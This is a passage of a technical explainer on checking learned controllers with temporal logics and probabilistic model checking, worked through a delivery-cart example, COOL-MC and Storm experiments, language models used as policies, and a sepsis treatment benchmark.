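and holds, because in "person ahead" the cart is already braking. Under "always drive", the same state carries "drive" instead of "brake", so the until is true there immediately and the requirement fails. These are the verdicts that action-based CTL gave, but now any CTL checker can produce them without a single extra state. A study of a sepsis treatment policy, which a later section describes, relies on this labelling.

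A chosen-action label describes the next step and a last-action label describes the step just taken, so a formula written for one labelling may be wrong for the other. With chosen-action labels, AG(brake → AX waiting) is true for the cart that brakes for people. With last-action labels it is false, because the cart is already waiting when "brake" becomes true, and its next state is clear, not waiting.

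### Where the shortcut breaks

A randomised policy has no single action to put into the label. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) calls these policies stochastic, meaning that they may choose different actions for the same observation. Suppose training gives the cart a policy that brakes for a person with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. The modeller can then insert a state for each action the policy may choose. From "person ahead", the chain moves to a "brake" state with probability 0.9 or a "drive" state with probability 0.1, then continues as before.

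CTL does not include these probabilities, so the result for this cart is the same as for one that drives on nine times out of ten. Many policy networks give every available action a nonzero probability. Every CTL formula then has the same truth value as it would for a policy that picks among the available actions at random. If the cart in use always takes the most probable action, the shortcut applies again, but the result covers only that version of the policy, not the randomised one.

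Policies with memory cause a different problem. If a cart brakes for the first person it meets and drives on at every later sighting, the state "person ahead" needs the label "brake" on some visits and "drive" on others. Making the memory part of the state solves this. The cart needs only one bit, which records whether it has braked before, and the model then has 11 reachable states, including two versions of "person ahead". A network that stores dozens of real numbers between steps has far too many memory states for this method.

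The shortcut does not work for events in the surroundings either, because several of them can start in the same state. From "moving", the cart may arrive or see someone, whatever its policy. The fact "person" identifies the sighting only because no other event leads to "person ahead". If a bump and a false alarm could lead to the same state, and a requirement applied only to bumps, the modeller would have to store the last event in the state.

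### What branching means under a fixed policy

Applying the policy also changes the meaning of "some future", because only the forks decided by chance are left in the tree.

Suppose a controller has an action "halt" that shuts the machine down safely. Checked on the induced chain, EF halt means that chance may lead to a state in which this policy halts. It does not mean that the controller could choose to halt, so it does not give the guarantee people might want, that the machine can always stop. If the policy never picks the action, EF halt is false even when the shutdown mechanism works. If an operator halts the machine by pressing a stop button, the halt is an event in the environment. EF halt then means that the operator may press the button and the machine may stop as a result, which is much closer to what people want to know.

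Engineers should therefore check questions about what a controller could do on the MDP, before applying the policy. On the cart's full model, AG(person → EX waiting) is true, so braking is possible whenever a person is ahead. On the chain induced by "always drive", the same formula is false. The first result is about the brakes and the second is about the policy, so an engineer who confuses them may look for a fault in the wrong place.

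Even on the full model, E can overstate what the controller is able to do by itself, because EF delivered is true if some combination of the controller's choices and lucky outcomes leads to a delivery. A probabilistic checker can separate choice from luck by computing the smallest and largest probability of an event over all policies. For the cart, the probability of a delivery ranges from 0.98 to 1, and the probability of contact from 0 to 0.02. So the controller can ensure a delivery with probability 1, and it can rule out contact altogether.

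### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same temporal operators as CTL but no path quantifiers. A formula describes a single run, and a model satisfies it if all its runs do. With chosen-action labels, the cart's requirement is

G(person → (¬drive W brake))

where W is the "unless" operator. LTL can define W in terms of the other operators, as (f U g) ∨ G f. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that UCTL cannot do this, because its grammar has no "or" between descriptions of runs, so UCTL needs "unless" as an operator of its own.

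This freedom helps with liveness. AF delivered fails for "brake for people" only because the cart could meet a person on every attempt. The LTL formula F G ¬person → F delivered exempts this run by requiring delivery only if people eventually stop appearing for good. CTL can express the same property, but only as ¬E[¬delivered U EG(¬delivered ∧ ¬person)], which few readers would recognise. CTL cannot express some other properties at all, such as F G ¬person by itself, which requires that on every run people eventually stop appearing for good.

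LTL cannot express AG EF delivered, the requirement that a delivery always remains possible. For a fixed policy that induces a finite Markov chain, a probabilistic checker can still check this kind of requirement using LTL, because AG EF f holds exactly when G F f (f is true infinitely often) has probability 1. The path quantifiers are most useful before the policy is applied, when some of the branching still comes from the controller's choices.

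LTL takes more computation to check. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual method, which translates the formula into an automaton that reads a run and tracks the requirement. The checker then combines the automaton with the controller's model, and the result can be exponentially larger than the original system. But the exponential growth comes from long formulas, and the automaton for the cart's requirement needs only three states: no sighting pending, a sighting not yet followed by a brake, and a violation.

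### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces the path quantifiers A and E by an operator with a bound. Hansson and Jonsson published it in 1994. Its grammar is

φ, ψ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | P⋈b[γ]

γ ::= Xφ | φ U ψ | φ U≤k ψ

where p is a fact about states, b is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. P⋈b[γ] holds in a state if the probability that a run from this state satisfies γ meets the bound. The operator U≤k is an until with a deadline of k steps, and F≤k is its abbreviated form. The blood bank's requirement is P<0.05[F≤200 stockout], which the policy that Gross checked satisfies.

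The CTL formula AG ¬contact fails for both of the cart's policies, but the PCTL formula P≤0.01[F contact] distinguishes them. "Always drive" hits someone with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so it fails the PCTL requirement. For the randomised policy, the probability x of ever driving on towards a person satisfies x = 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9x), which gives about 1.1%. Contact follows in a fifth of these cases, so its probability is about 0.2% and the policy meets the requirement.

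When a policy is randomised, the probability of an action in a given state depends on whether the policy has already drawn its action there. In the state "person ahead", the policy has not yet drawn an action, and the chance of driving on is 0.1. If the modeller splits this state into a "brake" copy and a "drive" copy, the policy has already drawn its action, so the chance is 0 in the "brake" copy and 1 in the "drive" copy. A requirement that this chance never exceed 0.2 is therefore true in the first model and false in the second.

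P≥1 is also weaker than A, because it tolerates violations that have probability 0. "Brake for people" therefore satisfies P≥1[F delivered] but not AF delivered. For most requirements on controllers, P≥1 is the better translation of "always", because designers rarely want to reject a policy over a run that will never occur. The result then depends on whether the model is right about which outcomes have probability 0.

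PCTL has no action names, so actions enter through one of the labellings above. Hermanns and colleagues developed a logic that keeps the names. Their action-based continuous stochastic logic (aCSL) applies to Markov chains in continuous time, where each transition has an action name and a rate, and the system waits for a random, exponentially distributed time before each step. An until in aCSL can restrict the actions on the way, the last action and the time allowed. In the notation used here,

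[see] P≥0.99[true {¬drive} U<2 {brake} true]

means that after a sighting, the cart brakes within 2 time units and without driving first, with probability at least 0.99. A further operator, S, bounds the share of time that the system spends in certain states in the long run. Unlike action-based CTL, aCSL treats silent steps like any others.

Hermanns and colleagues could not reuse De Nicola and Vaandrager's translation unchanged. Inserting a state into a timed transition replaces one exponential waiting time with two in a row, whose sum is never exponential, and formulas in the logic can distinguish the two cases. The translation works if the inserted states take no time, or if each state stores the last action, but both versions require changes to the state-based checker and enlarge the model. Hermanns and colleagues therefore wrote a direct algorithm and tried it on a model of a mainframe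 computer with four processors. One requirement was that after a failure, the system should be running again within 5 time units with a probability above 0.9. Their largest model had 110,946 states, which they reduced to 21,648 by merging states with equivalent behaviour. Checking this requirement then took 92 seconds.

These chains contain no choices for a controller to make. Using aCSL on a learned controller would require applying the policy first and having reason to believe that the waiting times are exponential.

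### What researchers use on learned controllers

An arXiv search found no published example of action-based CTL applied to neural or reinforcement-learned controllers. The search did not cover individual tools, so it may have missed studies that use CADP, KandISTI or mCRL2, another toolset that checks mu-calculus formulas.

Published work mostly uses logics that refer to states. Marzari and colleagues' survey states temporal requirements in LTL, over MDPs whose states are labelled with facts. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a conference tutorial, also teaches LTL and its safety fragment, using a small Pac-Man game in which the player must avoid a ghost. For probabilities, researchers use PCTL. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* takes an MDP, a trained policy and a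 PCTL formula, and passes the resulting model to the probabilistic model checker Storm.

Controllers with continuous states and actions often need signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas describe how quantities such as speed or distance change over time. STL can also measure how strongly a run satisfies or violates a requirement, a value called robustness. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses robustness to guide a controller's training, so the requirement influences the policy before it is checked.

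The shortcut probably explains part of this pattern. Most studies check a fixed policy, and if that policy is deterministic and memoryless, a state-based tool can already check properties of its actions. Action-based CTL is more useful when the requirement concerns the order of events in the surroundings, or when the model comes from a language that describes a system by its actions.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Logic | Model to check |
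|---|---|---|---|
| order of actions and events | after a sighting, no drive before a brake | action-based CTL | transition system with named steps |
| actions combined with measurements | no driving while a person is within two metres | UCTL | model with both kinds of label |
| actions of a deterministic memoryless policy | the cart brakes whenever a person is ahead | CTL with chosen-action labels | induced chain |
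| what the controller could do | whenever a person is ahead, braking is possible | CTL or action-based CTL | full model, before applying the policy |
| what the controller can bring about by itself | some policy delivers with probability 1 | PCTL, with the largest or smallest probability over all policies | MDP |
| long-run patterns within a run | if people stop appearing, the cart delivers | LTL | induced chain |
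| limit on a probability | stockout within 200 steps has a probability below 5% | PCTL | induced chain |
| limit on a probability, with named actions and real time | after a sighting, a brake within 2 seconds with probability 99% | aCSL | continuous-time Markov chain with named steps |
| margins in continuous quantities | the distance to a person stays above one metre, and by how much | STL | recorded or simulated runs |

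## Checking a trained policy on a finite model

Most checks of a trained policy run on its induced chain. For the cart, one can write the chain by hand. If the policy is a neural network, a program has to build the chain by running the network on each state to get its action. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross and three co-authors presented in 2022, does this and passes the result to the model checker Storm.

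### Building the induced chain

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Describe the environment as an MDP, usually in the PRISM language. Each state is then a list of whole numbers, such as a position and a fuel level, and each action comes with a condition that determines where it is available.
2. Start at the initial state.
3. Ask the policy for its action in that state.
4. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability, and ignore the other actions.
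5. Attach to each new state the facts that hold in it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each new state until no more appear.
7. Pass the finished chain and the formula to the model checker.

For the policy "brake for people", the exploration goes as follows.

| State | Policy's choice | States it leads to | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | drive | moving | moving |
| moving | no choice | delivered (0.9), person ahead (0.1) | delivered, person ahead |
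| delivered | no choice | delivered | none |
| person ahead | brake | waiting | waiting |
| waiting | no choice | clear | none |

The chain has five states. "Passing" and "contact" never appear, because the cart can reach them only by driving on when a person is ahead. The chain for "always drive" has six states and lacks only "waiting".

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the modeller has to make sure the exploration ends. Suppose the cart's model also counted the people the cart has met, with no upper limit. Under "brake for people", every encounter would then create new states that differ from earlier ones only in the count, and the program would never finish. The Python library that Volk and colleagues use guards against this by limiting the number of states.

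The facts in step 5 come mostly from the PRISM model. In Gross's platelet model, they include "empty", "full" and "weekend". COOL-MC can add facts about the policy itself, such as the action it chooses in a state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* uses facts of this kind.

A policy network has one output per action, and COOL-MC takes the action with the largest output. If that action is unavailable, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). The model-checking result therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and a deployed controller that handles unavailable actions differently may behave differently.

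The policy may also receive less than the full state. In Gross's study of bridge maintenance, the policy receives an observation O(s), and the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(O(s)), s′). Suppose fog made "person ahead" look like "clear" to the cart's camera. The policy would then have to drive in both states, since driving is the only action available in "clear". The chain would still treat them as separate states, so the checker would find the resulting hits.

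COOL-MC can also change the observation before it queries the policy. For example, one can report every fuel level from 6 to 10 to a taxi's policy as 6 and check how well the taxi performs with this coarse gauge. Alternatively, if the gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC can allow every action the policy would choose at any of them. This leaves some choices open, so the result is an MDP again, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities over those choices.

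COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one environment and check it in another, and it assumes no formal relation between the two. If the training simulator and the PRISM model differ, the result holds for the PRISM model. Users can avoid this mismatch by training in the PRISM model itself, through an interface that COOL-MC provides.

### How much smaller the chain is

Gross and co-authors compared the sizes of full MDPs and induced chains for networks that they had trained themselves.

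| Environment | States in the full MDP | States in the induced chain |
|---|---|---|
| Smart grid | 271 | 40 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 |

Applying a policy shrinks a model a lot when most of the branching comes from the controller's choices, but very little when it comes from the surroundings. The taxi has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. Under a fixed policy, it drives much the same routes every time, so most combinations of position, fuel level and passenger never occur. In collision avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. It chooses only its own moves, and the three can end up in any combination of positions, which gives 100 × 100 × 100 states.

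Even in collision avoidance, the chain has 29 million transitions, compared with the MDP's 119 million, because each state keeps only one of its four actions.

### Checking the cart's braking requirement

The cart's requirement, AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true], refers to actions, so the program that builds the chain must keep the action names on the transitions. COOL-MC gives Storm a chain to check against PCTL formulas, which don't contain action names, but the same exploration can produce a labelled transition system for an action-based checker.

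The checker works from the inside of the formula outwards and computes, for each part, the set of states where it holds. For E[φ {α} U {β} ψ], it proceeds as follows:

- Begin with the states where φ holds and from which a β-step leads to a state where ψ holds.
- Add every state where φ holds and from which a silent step or an α-step leads into the set.
- Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

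This process always ends because a finite model has finitely many states to add. For the cart's bad run, E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true], both φ and ψ are "true". The set begins with the states from which the cart drives, and the checker then works backwards along every step except a brake.

| Round | "Always drive" | "Brake for people" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear, person ahead | clear |
| 2 | adds moving, which leads to "person ahead" by a see-step | adds waiting, which leads to "clear" by a pass-step |
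| 3 | no change | no change |

Under "brake for people", the state "person ahead" stays out of the set because its only step is a brake, even though that step leads to "waiting", which is in the set.

The checker evaluates the rest of the formula in two more passes. The part [see] ¬E[…] fails in any state from which a see-step leads into the set. Under "always drive", it fails in "moving", because seeing a person leads to "person ahead". AG then fails in every state from which the cart can reach "moving", including the initial state "clear". The checker retraces the steps that led to these results to produce a counterexample, the run drive, see, drive. Under "brake for people", the see-step leads to a state outside the set, so nothing fails and the requirement holds.

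Mateescu writes the same computation as an equation, in which ⟨α⟩ stands for a single step that may also be silent:

E[φ {α} U {β} ψ] = μX. φ ∧ (⟨β⟩ ψ ∨ ⟨α⟩ X)

The symbol μ means the least fixed point, the smallest set X that equals the right-hand side. Larger sets can also satisfy the equation. Under "brake for people", for example, the equation would still hold if both "moving" and "delivered" were added to the set, because "moving" leads to "delivered" by an arrive-step, "delivered" leads back to itself by an idle step, and neither step is a brake. But the cart cannot drive from either state without braking first. Starting from the empty set and adding only states from which the cart can later drive without braking first avoids this error.

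The rule for an until with A is stricter, because a state joins the set only if it has at least one step and every step from it qualifies. Under "brake for people", the requirement that a brake follows every sighting, AG [see] A[true {true} U {brake} true], holds because the only step from "person ahead" is a brake, so this state joins in the first round. For the claim that every run contains an arrival, the set stays empty under both policies. "Moving" cannot join because the cart may see a person instead of arriving, and "passing" cannot join because the cart may hit the person.

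### Computing probabilities

Probabilities require equations instead of sets. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching "contact" from state s. It is 1 in "contact" itself and 0 in every state from which the cart cannot reach "contact". In all other states, it is the average of the values in the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Under "always drive", this gives:

- x(passing) = 0.8 × x(delivered) + 0.2 × x(contact) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
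- x(person ahead) = x(passing) = 0.2
- x(moving) = 0.9 × x(delivered) + 0.1 × x(person ahead) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- x(clear) = x(moving) = 0.02

The policy therefore violates the requirement P≤0.01[F contact]. "Brake for people" satisfies it because its chain does not contain "contact", so the probability of reaching "contact" is 0 from every state.

Before solving the equations, the checker has to find the states with probability 0, which it can do by searching the chain's transitions. Without this step, the idle loop would give the equation x(delivered) = x(delivered), which any number satisfies.

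Loops that the cart can leave cause no such problem. Let y be the probability that "brake for people" eventually delivers the parcel when the cart starts in "clear". The cart delivers it on the first attempt with probability 0.9, and otherwise brakes, waits and returns to "clear". So y = 0.9 + 0.1y, which gives y = 1, even though the run that repeats this loop forever never delivers the parcel.

When a property has a deadline, the checker computes the probability for 0 steps, uses that to compute it for 1 step, and so on up to the limit, so it does not need to solve equations. Under "always drive", the cart needs at least four steps to hit someone, so P(F≤3 contact) is 0, while P(F≤4 contact) is 0.02.

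Papers in this field often call such results exact, meaning that the checker computes them from the whole chain instead of estimating them from sample runs. Storm still has a small numerical error, so Gross lowers each required probability by 0.0001 to allow for it. A result within 0.0001 of a bound does not settle whether the policy meets that bound.

Storm can also compute the highest probability that any policy can achieve, which helps in judging a trained one. Frozen Lake is a standard test on a 4 × 4 grid of ice with a goal and four holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. A network that Gross and co-authors trained for 100,000 episodes falls into the water with probability 0.18. For comparison, no policy can reach the goal with a probability above 0.822. If a designer required 0.9, no amount of training would be enough,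 and the designer would have to change the requirement or the environment.

### Randomised policies

For a randomised policy, the program has to follow every action that the policy might choose. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker keep each action with a probability above zero and combine the policy's probabilities with those of the environment:

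P^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In their example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, so the chain moves there with probability 0.06. For the cart that brakes nine times out of ten, "person ahead" leads to "waiting" with probability 0.9 and to "passing" with probability 0.1. This chain contains all seven states.

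The sum merges actions that lead to the same state, so a requirement that refers to actions still needs an inserted state for each action.

An easier method is to check only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker tried both methods on the same trained networks.

| Environment and event | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 seconds) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 seconds) |
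| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 seconds) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 seconds) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0 (8,192 states, 146 seconds) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 seconds) |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects. The policy never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide if it draws its actions at random. The likely reason is that the requirement has no time limit, so even a small recurring risk eventually leads to a collision. An engineer who checks the deterministic version but deploys the randomised one would miss this failure.

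Gross and Spieker also checked the full MDPs without any policy. For Freeway, this took less than a tenth of a second because it required no network queries, and it gave a probability of 1 for crossing safely. That is the best any policy could achieve, while the trained network's probability is 0.7.

The formula requires the policy's action probabilities, which an ordinary policy network outputs directly. These are harder to obtain for a policy that runs on a quantum computer, because each measurement of its circuit gives a random result. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculates them by simulating the circuit, including the errors its hardware might introduce. The resulting chain is exact if the policy was trained in a simulator with the same noise. For a policy trained on a physical device, the chain is an idealised approximation,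 because nobody knows the device's noise precisely. Some kinds of noise consistently made the policies worse, but a low level of amplitude damping noise sometimes improved them.

### Language models as policies

The procedure uses only the policy's answers, so the policy can be any program that names an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used language models as policies in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. For each state, their tool writes a prompt describing the task and the current situation. The model replies in words, and a parser turns the reply into an action, or uses a default if it finds none. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The result therefore applies to the prompt, the model and the parser together.

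They tested five small open models on a single local computer. The table gives the probability of the unwanted event in each environment, with a network trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake agent falls into water | Stock trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
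| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral never reaches the goal on Frozen Lake, although its 0 looks like the best result in the table. Its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells. On this grid, the only way to avoid the water while visiting just four cells is to choose up every time and slide back and forth along the top row. The policy meets the safety requirement without attempting the task. Detecting this requires checking the probability of reaching the goal as well. The zeros in the stock market may have a similar cause, since Gross and colleagues report only the risk of bankruptcy and not whether the trader reached the target capital.

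The comparison with the trained network is also uneven in the taxi environment, because the prompt asks the language model only to reach the gas station before the fuel runs out, while the network learned to transport passengers. All five models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how larger ones would perform.

A more recent approach uses language models to write the policy instead of using them as the policy. Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM model and the requirement, and asked for all the numerical weights of a small policy network. Storm then checked each network. In all 18 runs, which covered Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a stock market task, the network achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. However, the PRISM models have at most 16,496 states, and Frozen Lake is so well known that the language models may have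 seen solutions during training.

In these experiments, the share of optimal decisions was also a poor guide to whether a policy met its requirements. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the runs from the initial state. Another network had to complete both jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel, and did so with probability 1. The language model then edited the network's weights to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of optimal decisions from 38% to 98%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0.

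Gross also checked six of the two-job networks on a version of the task with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this failure because its runs end when the second job is done.

### Queries, time and state explosion

The procedure evaluates the policy once per reachable state, and for a randomised policy each evaluation returns the full list of action probabilities. The network's size and design affect only how long each evaluation takes. Methods that instead translate the network's arithmetic into constraints do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons, according to Gross and Spieker. The drawback of using only the policy's outputs is that they do not explain why the network produced them, which requires analysing the network itself.

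Querying the policy usually takes most of the time. For James Bond, Gross and co-authors needed 1,997 seconds to build the chain and 0.28 seconds to check it. Language models can be much slower. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state.

Mateescu shows why checking an action-based CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. His method creates a true-or-false variable for each combination of a state and a part of the formula, with an equation that links it to the variables of the next states. Solving the equations takes time proportional to the number of variables and links. The CADP toolbox creates the equations only as needed, starting from the initial state, and stops once it has determined whether the formula holds there. If a controller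 breaks its requirement early, such a checker could find the violation after a few queries, without building the rest of the chain.

The main limit is the number of states, which multiplies with every detail the modeller adds. Researchers call this state explosion. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, the model has 90 states. With four kinds and four pieces of each, as in the version sold, it has about 22,500.

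For collision avoidance, a laptop with 8 GB of memory could check the induced chain on grids up to 11 × 11. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP was already too large for Storm, while the induced chain took 52 minutes to build and about 4 minutes to check. On a 12 × 12 grid, the program built a chain with 3 million states and 89 million transitions, but Storm could not check it. Adding one row and one column multiplies the number of transitions by about 1.7, so doubling the memory would allow only a slightly larger grid. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

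## A sepsis treatment policy checked by its actions

Storm can examine every possible policy, as well as the trained one, in a model with a few hundred states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does both for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, the trained policy sets the patient's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

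### A model built from patient records

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) presented the model in *ICU-Sepsis* as a benchmark for learning algorithms. They took the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients from a database of intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012, and cut each record into four-hour windows. They described each window by 47 features, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and recent fluid intake, and grouped similar windows into clusters, each of which is a state. With three further states for survival, death and the end of the run, the benchmark has 716 states. Gross adds an initial state, from which the patient's condition on admission is drawn at random, for a total of 717.

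An action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, so there are 25 actions, including no treatment. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a), where C(s, a) is the number of times clinicians gave dose a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times the patient was in s′ one window later.

This ratio means little for a dose that clinicians hardly ever gave in that state. If they gave it 20 times or fewer, the benchmark still lets a policy choose it, but simulates one picked at random from the doses they gave more than 20 times. The model therefore contains no outcomes of treatments that clinicians avoided. A policy that picks doses at random saves 78% of the simulated patients, the same share as the policy Choudhary and colleagues estimated from the clinicians' decisions.

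### What any policy can achieve

Gross first used Storm to compute the smallest and largest probabilities of several events over all policies. For these queries, COOL-MC determined which facts held in each state by comparing the state's features with thresholds. The fact "high_sofa" means that the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter of values. Similarly, "high_lactate" means that lactate is in its top quarter, and "low_bp" here means that mean blood pressure is below the 25th percentile.

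| Event | Run property | Smallest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| survival | F survived | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| survival without severe organ failure on the way | ¬high_sofa U survived | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| severe organ failure together with high lactate | F (high_sofa ∧ high_lactate) | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| severe organ failure at some point | F high_sofa | 0.4428 | not reported |
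| low blood pressure at some point | F low_bp | 0.5274 | not reported |

The choice of policy can change the survival rate by about 24 percentage points. But even the worst policy in this model gives only doses that clinicians gave regularly, so 0.633 does not measure how much harm a bad policy could do in a hospital.

Gross calls low blood pressure unavoidable for 52.74% of patients. This figure includes everyone who already has it on admission, which no policy could prevent. Since the first step of every run is the admission, P=?[X low_bp] would give their share, where P=? returns the probability instead of comparing it with a bound. Subtracting this share from 0.5274 would give the share of patients who develop low blood pressure later whatever the policy does.

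The bounds in different rows can also come from different policies. A policy that keeps the most patients out of the low-pressure states may save fewer lives than the one that reaches 0.8751.

### Training with the answers available

The policy is a neural network with four fully connected layers of 512 neurons each. It receives the 47 average feature values of the current cluster and chooses a dose.

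Gross trained it in two phases. In the first phase, the network made 65 passes over the data, learning to imitate the choice made in each state by a policy that Storm had already computed as optimal for survival. This method is called behavioural cloning. In the second phase, the network trained on 25,000 simulated patients using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A shield between the network and the simulation had a list of all the optimal doses in each state. If the network chose a dose that was not on the list, the shield replaced it with a random one from the list.

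Gross calls the listed doses safe, but the list depends only on survival. This shield would replace a dose that lowered the chance of survival by a thousandth, but it would allow any listed dose, no matter how sharply it differed from the previous dose.

The chain induced by the trained policy has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full model. It still has all 717 states, so fixing the policy made no state unreachable. The survival probability on the chain is 0.8751, which equals the best possible value to four decimal places.

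### Asking about doses

The policy is deterministic and memoryless, so each state can be labeled with the dose the policy chooses there. Three of Gross's queries use these labels, which he writes as fl0_vp0 to fl4_vp4, where the first number is the fluid level and the second is the vasopressor level.

| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient survive with no treatment throughout? | P=?[fl0_vp0 U survived] | 0.2159 |
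| Does the policy ever give maximum fluids without vasopressors? | P=?[F fl4_vp0] | 0.5414 |
| Does the policy ever give the maximum of both? | P=?[F fl4_vp4] | 0.1029 |

The share of states in which the policy chooses a dose differs from the share of patients who receive it, so counting labels would not have given these answers. The policy chooses the maximum of both drugs in only 2.8% of the states, but about one patient in ten reaches such a state. It chooses maximum fluids without vasopressors in 20.4% of the states, and more than half of the patients receive this dose at some point.

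The first result is the share of all patients who both stay untreated and survive. To get the survival rate of untreated patients, one would divide it by P=?[fl0_vp0 U (survived ∨ died)], the share who stay untreated until the end, which Gross does not report.

The formula fl0_vp0 U survived must also hold in the initial state, before the patient is admitted. Since the result is above zero, the initial state must also carry the label fl0_vp0, even though no treatment decision applies there. With a different label, the result would have been 0 for every policy. Writing (initial ∨ fl0_vp0) U survived avoids depending on this arbitrary label.

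A more serious problem is that a label may name a dose that the patient doesn't get. Gross treats all 25 doses as available in every state, but the benchmark replaces a rarely given dose with a random choice among the regular ones. An optimal policy can choose a rare dose only where all the regular doses lead to equally good survival, because otherwise the random choice would be worse than the best regular dose. The obvious case is a state with only one regular dose, where all 25 choices have the same effect and the shield accepts any of them. Every simulated patient in a state labelled "no treatment" may then receive fluids. Choudhary and colleagues publish a list of the regular doses in each state, so a modeller can prevent this by removing all the others.

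### Withholding vasopressors at low blood pressure

Gross mentions a question that a clinician might ask, but does not compute the answer: how likely is the policy to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure? Let vp0 stand for fl0_vp0 ∨ fl1_vp0 ∨ fl2_vp0 ∨ fl3_vp0 ∨ fl4_vp0, which covers every dose without a vasopressor. The query is then

P=?[F (low_bp ∧ vp0)]

and gives the share of patients from whom the policy withholds vasopressors at least once while their blood pressure is low. Dividing it by P=?[F low_bp] gives the share among patients who ever have low blood pressure. If the clinician is interested only in the policy's first reaction, the query becomes P=?[¬low_bp U (low_bp ∧ vp0)].

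A high value would not prove the policy wrong, because "low" here means low compared with other values in the data, and a doctor may have good reasons to try fluids first. A clinician could use the query to see how often the situation arises, and the states behind the answer to find which patients to look at.

Choudhary and colleagues raise a concern that is about the order of actions. Vasopressor doses should change gradually, they write, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a policy that looks only at the current state may jump between doses. If the chain's transitions keep their dose names and the admission step has a name of its own, action-based CTL can forbid the largest jump:

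AG [vp0] [vp4] false

The action formula vp0 covers all doses with no vasopressor, and vp4 covers all doses with the maximum. The requirement means that the maximum vasopressor dose never directly follows a window with no vasopressor. With state labels, P=?[F (vp0 ∧ P>0[X vp4])] gives the probability of reaching a state from which such a jump is possible. Computing the probability of the jump itself requires the LTL formula F (vp0 ∧ X vp4), because PCTL does not allow an X inside an F without a probability operator in between. Both state-based versions have to exempt the initial state, or a maximum dose on admission would count as a jump.

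### The previous fluid dose

Gross also used two methods to examine which features drive the policy's choices. The first, feature pruning, sets all the weights that lead out of one input to zero, so the network no longer receives that feature. He then rebuilt the chain and computed the survival probability again. Removing "input_4hourly", the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, reduced survival more than removing any other feature. The drop also shows that the shield was no longer active during the checks, because an active shield would have restored the optimal doses. The figure of 0.8751 therefore describes the network without the shield.

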